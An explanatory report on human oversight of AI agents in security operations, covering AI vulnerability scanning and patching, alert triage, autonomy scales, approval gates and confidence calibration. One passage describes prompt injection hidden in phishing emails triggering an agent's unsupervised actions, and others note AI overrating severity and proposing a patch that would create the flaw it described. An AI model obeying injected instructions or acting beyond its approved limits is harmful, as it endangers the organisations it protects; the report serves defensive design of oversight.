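# Human oversight of AI in security operations: thresholds, approval, supervisory scale and limits on autonomous action

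## AI in security operations and the points where people can intervene

Security operations is the everyday work of protecting an organisation's computer systems. It consists of finding and fixing software weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and detecting and stopping attacks. In larger organisations, a team called a security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks and responds when something looks wrong.

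*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes early tools in these centers that matched log entries against fixed rules, and later ones that ran prewritten responses. Large language models do more, including reading source code and logs, proposing explanations and writing fixes. When they run as agents (AI systems that plan and act through other software), they also carry out the fixes. Human oversight of this work means deciding which steps a person must approve, which a person should watch, and which someone can check afterwards.

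In this report, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A finding is a claim, by a tool or a person, that a system contains a vulnerability. An alert is a signal that an attack may be under way.

### One vulnerability, from scan to recheck

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, illustrates what AI code review adds with the example of a developer who builds a working feature that stores user input in a database but forgets to check the input first. Traditional checks would probably pass the code because it breaks no obvious rule, while an AI reviewer can flag that an attacker could insert malicious data.

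The first stage is scanning the code. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* on Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, the scan starts with a threat model, a summary of where outsiders can reach the program and what the program trusts. The tool then checks the code changes for likely flaws. Google splits the same job among several agents. One picks out risky parts of the design, others read the code there, and a further group removes duplicates and weak claims. Without that filtering, less than 7% of what naive AI scanning reports is real, according to Betz and Shah (2026) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. A false finding at this stage wastes a few hours of someone's time, which is less serious than letting a flaw ship to customers.

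The tool then tries to validate the claim by attacking the program. Codex Security and the agent in Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* both do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where damage cannot spread. A successful attack is good evidence for the claim, but a failed one is only weak evidence of safety because the sandbox may lack some setting that the real system has. When an attack fails, Codex Security therefore leaves the finding marked as unvalidated and keeps the logs for an engineer.

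Even a working attack leaves questions that the software's maintainers are better placed to answer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists some of them, including whether the flawed component is reachable and whether the problem falls outside what the project undertakes to protect. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. After some hours of work, the curl team kept one. Of the other four, three were false and one was an ordinary bug.

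A severity rating determines the order in which flaws are fixed, so an inflated rating delays work on a more dangerous flaw, and a rating that is too low leaves a serious one open. AI has tended to rate flaws too high. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had people reproduce the findings, rate them again and check for existing fixes before reporting them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 real but only 1,094 high or critical, so more than a third did not merit that rating. Garrity, who works for a vendor of vulnerability data, later compared ratings for the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both the AI and the maintainers had rated. The AI had put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers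 had put 51.3% there. Inflated ratings may be fixable. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI reported cutting over-rated findings by more than 90% during testing, though buyers cannot work out from that percentage how many remain.

The AI then writes a fix. Codex Security only proposes the fix, and a person must review and submit it. curl's experience supports requiring that review. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the report and write the fix. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

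Testing catches some of these errors. In Google's internal process, an agent recompiles the code and runs the existing tests, and only fixes that pass go to a human reviewer. But tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a patch can pass them all and still break an unusual customer setup.

A fix protects people only once it reaches the production system, the live system that customers or the business depend on. Deployment is also the first step at which a bad patch can cause an outage, but delaying it leaves the flaw open for longer. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, a Google manager estimates that finding a flaw takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days.

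The last step is a recheck, in which someone repeats the original attack and confirms that it now fails. Systems also drift away from their approved settings over time. Betz and Shah describe software that continuously checks Google Cloud's production systems for drift and starts an AI repair when it detects a violation. In their account, a human reviews code fixes before they go in, but they describe no reviewer at this step.

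### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose monitoring software on an employee's laptop reports an unfamiliar program trying to log in to a file server. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC practitioners surveyed said that alerts from endpoints (laptops, servers and similar devices) trigger a response from their team, and 78% named automated alerts from the system that collects an organisation's logs in one place.

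In detection, AI learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If it misses a compromised laptop, the attacker stays in the network. Mohsin and colleagues cite 2024 IBM figures showing that a breach takes an average of 204 days to identify and another 73 to contain.

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. The volume of alerts makes this difficult. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. AI can group related alerts, rank them and suppress those that look harmless. Passing on a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, but closing a real alert may do far more harm, and the error is hard to notice because nobody has a reason to open that alert again.

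During an investigation, the AI gathers logs from the laptop, the server and the user's account, and drafts an explanation of what happened. A wrong explanation can send responders to the wrong machine. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that investigation had become the most common use of AI in security, at 47% of respondents. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times.

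Containment limits the attack, for example by cutting the laptop off the network or disabling the user's account. If the AI cuts off a harmless laptop, one employee loses a morning's work, but cutting off the file server by mistake may stop work across a whole office. Yet waiting an hour for approval during a real intrusion can give the attacker enough time to move from the laptop to the server. Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. Zeltser, whose Security Autonomy Matrix is a framework for deciding how much authority security agents should have, points out that an agent can reconnect an isolated machine, but that killing a suspicious program destroys the contents of its memory, which may be the only evidence of the attack.

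During recovery, the team rebuilds or restores the affected machines. AI can plan the order, start the restoration and compare the result with a known good state. Restoring too early may bring the attacker back along with the data, and restoring the wrong copy can wipe out legitimate work. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts automated recovery but wants a person to approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as system restoration and data rollback.

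### Counting the errors

Both paths depend on judging whether an attack or flaw is real. The system can err by flagging something harmless (a false positive) or by missing a real attack or flaw (a false negative). In the invented example below, a system screens 1,000 events, 20 of which belong to attacks.

| | Part of an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 18 true positives | 72 false positives | 90 |
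| System stays silent | 2 false negatives | 908 true negatives | 910 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks, here 18 out of 90, or 20%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, 72 out of 980, or about 7%. Even with high recall and a low false-positive rate, the system produces four false alarms for every correct alert, because harmless events far outnumber attacks.

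An analyst who works through the 90 alerts will learn the precision. Recall is much harder to measure because the two missed attacks are among the 910 events that nobody opened. Bromiley found that 37% of respondents track precision, 25% track recall and 17% track the false-positive rate.

Precision also depends on whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings. Of the 45 findings that curl received in November, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, a precision of 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and including them raises precision to 91% (41 of 45). Stenberg adds that the project had recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities, so part of the low figure comes from curl's own policy.

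Anthropic's precision was also 91% (1,587 real findings out of 1,752), but most of the judges were outside security firms, and they reviewed findings the model had rated as serious. Garrity doubts that figure because by September the ledger held 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. Those counts are a fair reason to question the figure, but they don't prove it wrong, because a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false and about 2,100 others had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix.

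### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an AI's action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the AI acts with nobody watching, and people learn what it did only if they check the records. Published autonomy scales divide this range into more levels.

Zeltser sorts human control by when it happens. A person can approve an action in advance, override it while it is under way, or roll it back afterwards. In the case of the suspicious laptop, an analyst could approve the isolation first. Or the agent could isolate machines on its own until an analyst sees a third healthy machine go offline and halts the run. Or somebody could reconnect the laptop the next morning.

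A person can override an action in progress only if it is slow enough to notice and stop, so someone nominally on the loop can't intervene when an agent finishes in two seconds. Rolling an action back afterwards works only if someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads, which rules out a sent email or a purged mailbox with no backup.

An agent can have different levels of human oversight for different actions. It might read logs freely, isolate a laptop under supervision and wait for approval before changing a server. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends roughly this division, with human approval for actions that are high-impact or change a system's state, and autonomy only for narrow, reversible actions approved in advance.

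### How much autonomy organisations grant

Most organisations say they keep a person in the loop. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of respondents said AI in their SOC can act with human approval. Another 14% said it can act independently, including taking some remediation actions, 13% said it only makes recommendations, and 2% said it plays no role. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, commissioned AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Most respondents held leadership posts.

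The answers vary with rank. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported that their AI acts independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, and 27% of the analysts said that their AI only recommends. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. That may be right, but the two groups may also work at different organisations, which could explain the gap. If Darktrace is right, the true share with AI that acts independently is below 14%.

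Bromiley's survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, covered 536 practitioners, all at organisations that use AI or plan to. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 vendors as sponsors, including Google and Microsoft. Only 41% of respondents said their organisation uses generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% described informal use with no policy. When asked how mature their AI deployment was, 7% called it fully autonomous, with very little oversight. This is consistent with Darktrace's 14%, since a SOC can let AI take a few remediation actions alone and still supervise the rest.

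He also asked where respondents trust AI to make decisions without human involvement. Of these, 49% chose classifying threats and 37% chose incident response, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, which any response depends on.

Crowley's survey, also for SANS, had 444 respondents, and the security vendor Horizon3.ai distributes a sponsored copy. In it, 79% use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined SOC workflow. This makes Darktrace's 70% less reassuring. An analyst who pastes logs into a chatbot and acts on the answer is literally in the loop, but nothing requires the analyst to check the answer, and there may be no record of it.

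Security leaders seem to want more automation than they are ready for. Strike48, which sells AI agents for SOCs, surveyed 100 of them for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026). In that survey, 84% agreed that agents should do first-line work, but only 22% were ready to automate it. Vendors have a stake in all four surveys, which also rely on what people said about their systems. Those answers may differ from what the systems' permissions allow.

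### More output than people can check

By May 2026, Anthropic was saying that progress in security used to be limited by how fast people could find vulnerabilities, but was now limited by how fast they could verify, disclose and patch the ones AI finds. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

Letting the AI act without approval risks errors like the backwards patch for curl. On a production system, such an error can reach customers before anyone reads the change. Holding every action for human review leaves flaws open while their fixes wait, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers with AI are shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation. An intruder on a laptop also remains there while a request to isolate it waits for approval. Because human attention is scarce,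 any workable design has to reserve it for actions where a mistake would do more harm than the delay.

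## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An organisation can grant an AI agent authority separately for each kind of action, so that a person approves only the actions that could do harm. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can search every mailbox in a company without changing anything, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a customer's order. If the agent had the same authority for every action, the organisation would have to either accept unchecked deletions or have someone approve thousands of harmless searches.

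Some products already support this. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, remediation in the company's email security tool waits for the security team's approval by default, and administrators can choose certain actions to run automatically. For files, Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a cruder division by folder, with one setting that requires approval before the tool acts on any file and another that requires it only in core folders. A request that nobody answers times out after seven days and counts as rejected. That prevents unwanted changes, but it leaves a malicious file in place as long as nobody looks at the queue.

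Autonomy can also vary within a single task. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues divide SOC work into 29 functions and sort them by the thought, attention and coordination they demand. They consider executing a technical response a strong candidate for automation because it demands little of all three, while choosing the response takes slow deliberation by a team. People could therefore approve a plan and let software carry it out. Yaich and colleagues have yet to test their framework in a working SOC. It also mostly measures the effort that automation would save, and a command that takes no thought to run can still disconnect a whole office.

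### Levels of autonomy and classes of action

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) defines a system's autonomy by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that definition, a simple script that disables accounts unprompted has far more autonomy than a highly capable model that only suggests diagnoses.

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix has five levels. At L0 (manual), a person does all the work. At L1 (advisory), the AI recommends or drafts, and a person performs every action. At L2 (supervised), the AI acts only after a person approves the action. At L3 (conditional), it acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions. At L4 (independent), it acts alone, and a person audits the results afterwards. The step from L2 to L3 transfers the most authority because L3 is the lowest level at which the AI can act without a person approving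 each action.

The matrix has one row for each workflow in which an AI mistake would be damaging or hard to undo. Each row lists a separate level for each of five classes of action.

| Class | Examples | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching logs, tickets or mailboxes | Changes nothing, but may expose sensitive data |
| Write | Isolating a laptop, disabling an account | Recoverable once somebody notices |
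| Send | Emailing a user, replying to an outside researcher | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Using up money or cloud quota | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removing a firewall rule, ending a running program, purging mail | May be permanent |

Write and delete actions are the hardest to tell apart. Zeltser's test is to list every change the action makes and ask whether the AI could reverse each one in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. The action is a write if the AI could reverse every change, and a delete otherwise. Isolating a laptop is a write because the AI can reconnect it. Quarantining a suspicious file is a delete because restoring the file requires a stored copy, which the security product discards after a set number of days.

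Zeltser still classes an action as a delete when a saved copy exists, and records the backup as a safeguard, even though a quarantined file can usually be restored. If a backup could turn a delete into a write, a team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding one, and the table would be wrong if the backup failed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that reversibility depends on what a tool does and what a rollback requires in practice, not on who authorised the action, so a manager's approval of a mailbox purge doesn't make the mail recoverable.

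When one command spans several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. If the AI may write at L3 but send only at L2, a command that disables an account and emails a supplier needs approval. A script belongs to the class of every action it performs. If nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should inspect and approve each run.

Two actions in the same class can need different levels of oversight. Restarting a stuck web server and killing a suspected attacker's program are both deletes because they end a running program, but only the second risks losing evidence. Zeltser therefore also weighs blast radius and reversibility for each workflow. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do, from one user to the whole business. Reversibility is whether a rollback can outpace that damage. If it cannot, the action needs an approval gate, a technical control that blocks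 it until an authorised person agrees.

Much of what security agents read also comes from attackers. A phishing email can contain hidden instructions for the agent (prompt injection), which can trigger any action it is allowed to take unsupervised. For workflows that take in untrusted content, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for every class of action where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. If a class has to stay above L2, the fallback is to set tighter limits on the systems the agent can reach. The agent's read access also needs limits, because injected instructions can make it collect data its task doesn't require.

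### Isolating a laptop

Besides the levels, each row lists an accountable person and the gate, which specifies who can approve, override or roll back an action. It also lists the harm that could still occur, the safeguard against it, the events that should reopen the decision, and an expiry date.

In Zeltser's sample row for endpoint isolation, which uses invented values, the agent reads at L4 and isolates machines at L2, and the SOC manager is accountable for it. An analyst approves each isolation, but isolating any server, or more than five workstations, requires the incident response lead's approval. The remaining risk is that the agent cuts off a machine the business depends on, so every isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release a machine within minutes. Three months of accurate isolations is grounds for moving the agent to L3, limited to high-confidence detections and five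 workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at L2 or return it there.

While analysts approve every isolation, they filter out the agent's worst proposals, so a quarter without mistaken isolations is partly due to them. The evidence for that promotion would be fairer if it counted everything the agent proposed, including what analysts rejected.

Designers also disagree about whether isolation is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) presents a SOC system with three tiers of permission. The system gathers data freely, quarantines an inbox once a checking agent has validated the reasoning, and needs an analyst's approval to disconnect a host, which it treats as irreversible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats isolation as reversible if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. His framework then lets AI isolate a production host within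 preset limits, and otherwise requires approval.

How isolation works in practice supports Ghanem. Microsoft warns that a device behind a full VPN tunnel, which routes all its traffic through the company network, cannot reach the Defender cloud service once isolated. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that the software on the device always starts the connection, so a release takes effect only when the device next checks in, and a user on such a VPN may have to disconnect it by hand. Microsoft's interface for releasing devices accepts 1,500 calls an hour, so an organisation that had wrongly isolated 5,000 machines would need about three hours just to send the releases. The limit of five workstations in Zeltser's row is therefore important, because it keeps the number of wrong isolations small enough for a help desk to reverse.

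Such errors would not be rare. *SENTINEL-RL* reached a precision of 91% on eight days of recorded network logins that it had not trained on. At that precision, an agent that isolated every machine it flagged would isolate a healthy one about one time in eleven.

### Cleaning up firewall rules

In the sample row for removing unneeded firewall rules, a monthly job starts the agent, which works at L4 when reading and at L3 when turning off rules unused for 90 days. Permanent deletion stays at L2, so an engineer approves each one. The network security lead is accountable for the row, which expires after six months. After the first outage traced to a cleanup, turning rules off should move back to L2. Two clean quarters would justify raising deletion to L3.

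Splitting removal into two steps keeps most of the benefit of automation without letting the agent make a permanent mistake. If an application stops working, somebody can turn the rule back on. But the 90-day test is unreliable for rules needed only once a year, such as one that lets a finance system send its annual accounts. The agent would turn that rule off without any visible effect, and an engineer might approve its deletion before the accounts were due.

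The agent may also turn off a rule that blocks traffic. Turning the rule back on closes the gap but doesn't remove anyone who got in while it was off. Zeltser notes the same problem with granting a permission. This counts as a write because the AI can withdraw the permission, but withdrawing it doesn't undo what the person did while holding it. A more careful firewall row would limit L3 to rules that allow traffic and keep blocking rules at L2.

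### Calculating autonomy from trust and risk

Mohsin and colleagues propose to calculate how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is whatever remains, H = 1 − A. Trust has its own formula:

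T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E is how well the AI explains itself, P is its past performance and U is its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. The values of A map onto five levels much like Zeltser's: about 0 for level 0, 0.2 to 0.4 for level 1, 0.4 to 0.6 for level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 for level 3 and 0.9 to 1.0 for level 4.

Suppose an agent proposes to disconnect a company's main file server from the network. The task is moderately complex (C = 0.5) and very risky (R = 0.9), trust is fairly high (T = 0.8), and both weights are 0.5. The first bracket is then 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Multiplying it by 1 − T = 0.2 gives 0.14, so A is 0.86. That value falls in a gap between levels 3 and 4, but the agent could act without approval at either level.

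In the worst case, complexity and risk are both 1. The first bracket then equals 1, and with T = 0.9, A is 0.9. The formula therefore assigns full autonomy to the riskiest and most complex task on the scale.

These results come from the formula itself. Whenever the two weights add up to 1 or less, the first bracket cannot exceed 1, so A cannot fall below T. At a trust of 0.9 and a risk weight of 0.5, raising the risk from zero to the maximum lowers autonomy by only 0.05. At perfect trust, risk has no effect. Larger weights would make risk count for more, but they can push A outside its scale. For example, A is −1 when both weights, complexity and risk are 1 and trust is 0.

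The trust formula also allows better explanations to increase an agent's autonomy even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Suppose the formula's three weights are equal, past performance is 0.7 and uncertainty is 0.3. Improving the explanations from 0.4 to 1 raises trust from 0.6 to 0.8, which raises autonomy for the file server from 0.72 to 0.86.

An organisation could use the formula with a separate trust score for each task, so that a good record on phishing would not carry over to servers, but this would not help where an agent has a good record on a task whose rare failures are disastrous. Mohsin and colleagues seem to intend something like separate scores, since they assign the investigation of a previously unknown flaw an autonomy of only 0.1 to 0.3. They also write that people should keep control of critical decisions such as taking down a service, but their equation includes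 neither this requirement nor separate scores.

High trust should not cancel high impact, because trust at best indicates how often the AI is wrong, while impact is how much harm each error does. Suppose an agent is wrong once in a hundred times. If it wrongly isolates a laptop, one person loses four hours, so the expected loss per action is 0.04 hours. If it wrongly shuts down the login server for 5,000 people for four hours, the expected loss is 200 hours, or 5,000 times as much. At T = 0.99 and weights of 0.5, the formula's results for these two actions could differ by no more than 0.01. There is also likely to be the least evidence for trust where impact is highest, since a SOC isolates many laptops and very few login servers.

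### What the simulated port shows

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, in wargames on a simulated port. Four attackers faced ten defenders across 55 virtual machines and targeted depth sensors, a conveyor belt and a driverless train. At first, analysts checked all of CyberAlly's output. It then acted with approval, and later handled some low-risk tasks under supervision.

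In the reported results, false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The exercise is reasonable evidence that an assistant connected to a SOC's tools can speed up a small team while people still approve the major actions.

The case study does not test the autonomy formula. It gives no values for C, R or T, and autonomy grew because analysts came to trust the assistant, without anyone calculating a level. It also had no comparison group doing the same exercises without CyberAlly, so some of the gain may come from defenders improving with practice. The assistant had trained on data from five of the project's own exercises, which may have made these attacks unusually familiar. Mohsin and colleagues call misclassifications rare but give no count, and they mention analysts reversing unintended blocks.

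In the train scenario, CyberAlly detected abnormal commands to the equipment that regulates speed and unloading, isolated the industrial controllers, and then suggested an inspection. That is a fast response in a simulation, but on a real railway somebody would first need to know what the train does when its controllers lose their connection.

### Setting a ceiling by impact

Alternatively, an action's impact can set the maximum level of autonomy, and evidence can determine how far below that maximum the AI must stay. Greater trust in the AI would not raise the maximum.

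*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that ExxonMobil applies to its own AI. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets an upper limit, and then decide what it may do based on risk, reversibility and accountability. One system that repairs gaps in drilling data could find and fix them alone, but a person supervises it because a bad repair can corrupt the systems that use the data. Another could take actions but is only allowed to advise oilfield engineers, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The paper shows that a large company can run this process, but it has no data on whether the process prevented any errors.

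Ghanem's more detailed rule permits full autonomy only if undoing the action is automatic and fast, the consequences are small, an independent check exists and attackers cannot shape the inputs. If the consequences are serious or the action is hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review, the AI may at most act with a person's approval for each action. If no good check exists and either the stakes are high or attackers can influence the inputs, the AI may only advise. People always make some decisions, including whether to disable a security control and whether to replace or retrain a model. Mohsin and colleagues' example of level 4, by contrast, includes an AI that continuously updates its own detection models.

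The table below applies both methods to three actions, with invented scores and weights of 0.5. The levels in the two right-hand columns are roughly equivalent.

| Action | C | R | T | Mohsin and colleagues' formula | Ghanem's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a hostile address, with automatic expiry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.985 (level 4) | L3 |
| Isolate the main file server, with no tested restoration | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 (between levels 3 and 4) | L2 |
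| Wipe and rebuild the login server | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 (level 4) | L2 |

Ghanem's rule has a gap. One of its routes to L3 covers urgent actions that are either reversible or independently checkable, without mentioning their consequences. Read literally, it would let an AI take an irreversible, high-impact action alone if the action were urgent and independently checkable. Elsewhere in the paper, he makes reversibility the defining property of anything AI may do at speed, which is the safer reading. The rule is also untested, and each organisation has to decide what counts as a serious consequence.

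Ceilings bring back the problem of delay, since wrongly isolating a file server at three in the morning may do less harm than letting ransomware run for ten more minutes. Ghanem proposes moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines in advance which actions the AI may take at speed and within what bounds. The AI may not take any action outside those bounds without approval, even when there is no time to get it. Some servers will be lost as a result. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm comes from acting wrongly and from failing to act, which an organisation can account for when it sets how confident the AI must be before acting.

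### Widening and withdrawing a grant

An agent's level of autonomy can rise or fall with the evidence, up to its ceiling. In Zeltser's matrix, only the accountable person can raise the level, however good the agent's record, and a significant change of model reopens the decision because the record came from the old model. *SENTINEL-RL* adds a test for new versions, which go live only if they catch enough of the attacks in a held-out set. How long a clean record must be depends partly on how many actions it covers, since two quarters with only a handful of firewall deletions would prove little.

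An event reopens a grant only if somebody notices it, so each row also has an expiry date. After that date, any level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. The rule also covers reading, so a team that forgets the date will have to approve log searches one by one. Zeltser intends that friction, but it also gives a busy team a reason to renew without looking at the evidence.

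Conditions can also change faster than permissions are reviewed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes continuously adjusting an agent's authority to match the evidence, up to a limit set by a person. The system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions. For example, a year of accurate isolations on office laptops might still be valid evidence but be weak evidence of how the agent would perform on a newly acquired factory network. The system narrows a permission when the evidence no longer supports it, and can restore it later.

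Withdrawing permission has to stop actions that were approved but have not yet run. In Shajari's example, an agent gets permission for a trade and queues the order, but its trading limit is reduced before the order goes out. Every permission carries a version number, so the final checkpoint can detect that this one is out of date and reject the order. A SOC has the same problem if it demotes an agent while forty approved isolations are still waiting to run. Shajari tested the mechanism only with simulated trading, so it is unknown how well it would work with security tools.

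An organisation can also give AI more autonomy by making its actions easier to undo. If the phishing agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of purging them, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can reasonably handle routine cases alone. Blocks on network addresses can expire automatically. Ghanem would let AI deploy a patch on its own if the patch has passed fixed tests, goes to a small group of machines first and rolls back automatically on failure.

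*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a rollback script for every action it proposes, and tries containment measures on a simulated copy of the network before running them. The simulation could reveal, for instance, that the agent is about to quarantine the only working DNS server, which machines need to find one another by name. However, a rollback script cannot restore wiped data that nobody backed up. Before raising an action's autonomy level because it has become reversible, a team should test the rollback on real machines, including one behind a VPN, and time it.

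## Confidence thresholds for acting, asking and dismissing

Within the limits on what it may do alone, an AI still has to decide whether to act on each alert, ask a person about it or dismiss it. A common design compares a confidence score with a threshold. A threshold of 90% is meaningful only if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be real. Even then, someone has to justify acting at 90% rather than 60% or 99.9%, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

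### Where scores come from

A conventional classifier, such as one trained on past network traffic, outputs a probability for each label, and the highest probability usually serves as its confidence. If several classifiers vote on an alert, the share that agree can serve as the confidence instead.

A team can estimate a language model's confidence from the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote its answer. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was, and insecure code can be very predictable because the training data contains plenty of it. The team can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the same investigation several times and count how often the verdicts agree.

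Stated confidence is the easiest of these to get, because it is available even when the vendor hides token probabilities. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), training a model on human preferences can damage the calibration of its token probabilities, and its stated confidence may then be more reliable than they are. But stated confidence depends on the prompt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models gave higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a novice, with little change in accuracy. A SOC that rewrites its agent's prompt could therefore move many alerts across a threshold with little change in the agent's accuracy.

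In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components while the model ran improved calibration substantially. A company that uses a model through an API cannot adjust its components, so it has to correct the confidence scores after the model produces them.

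### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, a team groups past alerts by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were real. Here is an invented example with 200 alerts.

| Score range | Alerts | Average score | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

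ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share real in group b − average score in group b|

n_b is the number of alerts in the group and N is the total. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, counting a real attack as 1 and a false alarm as 0. A score of 95% on a false alarm contributes 0.9025 to that average, while the same score on a real attack contributes only 0.0025.

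Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the error that matters because it averages over all confidence levels. If a system isolates laptops whenever its score exceeds 90%, the team should worry about a 25-point gap between confidence and accuracy in that range, even if scores around 55% are well calibrated. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) makes this criticism of ECE and recommends also reporting how many errors remain among the predictions a system accepts.

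A low expected calibration error does not show that a system's scores can separate attacks from false alarms. If 18% of alerts are real, a system that gives every alert a score of 18% is perfectly calibrated but useless for triage.

When confidence scores are too high or too low, a team can recalibrate them against the final verdicts on its own past alerts, using only alerts that the model did not train on. The alerts should be the team's own because the same score can mean different things at a bank and at a university.

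Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number T. A T above 1 usually pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the raw score and a and b are fitted to past outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In the example above, it would map scores between 90% and 100% to about 70%. It can follow any rising pattern, but with few past cases it also fits random variation in them.

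These corrections normally leave the alerts in the same order, apart from ties. If a real attack scored lower than a harmless login before recalibration, it will not score higher afterwards. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 13 uncertainty measures on seven code models and found that recalibration often improved the calibration figures but did not reliably improve the choice of which predictions to accept, and confident errors remained. The unchanged order probably explains much of this result. On vulnerability detection, the models were right only 60% to 64% of the time, in a dataset where 54% of the functions were vulnerable. The models were small by current standards, but rescaling would not fix a large model that ranked alerts badly either.

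### How well language models' scores hold up

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular security weakness, then ran functional tests and exploits against the code they wrote. The models' stated confidence that their code was secure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, and almost all of the error was overconfidence. Token probabilities were far less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that exposed them.

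Some of this overconfidence comes from how the experiment scored answers. Siddiq and colleagues asked how likely the code was to be secure if it passed its functional tests, but they counted code that failed those tests as insecure. Calibration improved when they looked only at code that passed.

The apparent best result, repeated sampling's near-zero expected calibration error, is circular. The method's confidence score was the share of 20 samples that passed the security tests, so it averaged the outcomes it was supposed to predict. A security operations center has no such test results when an alert arrives.

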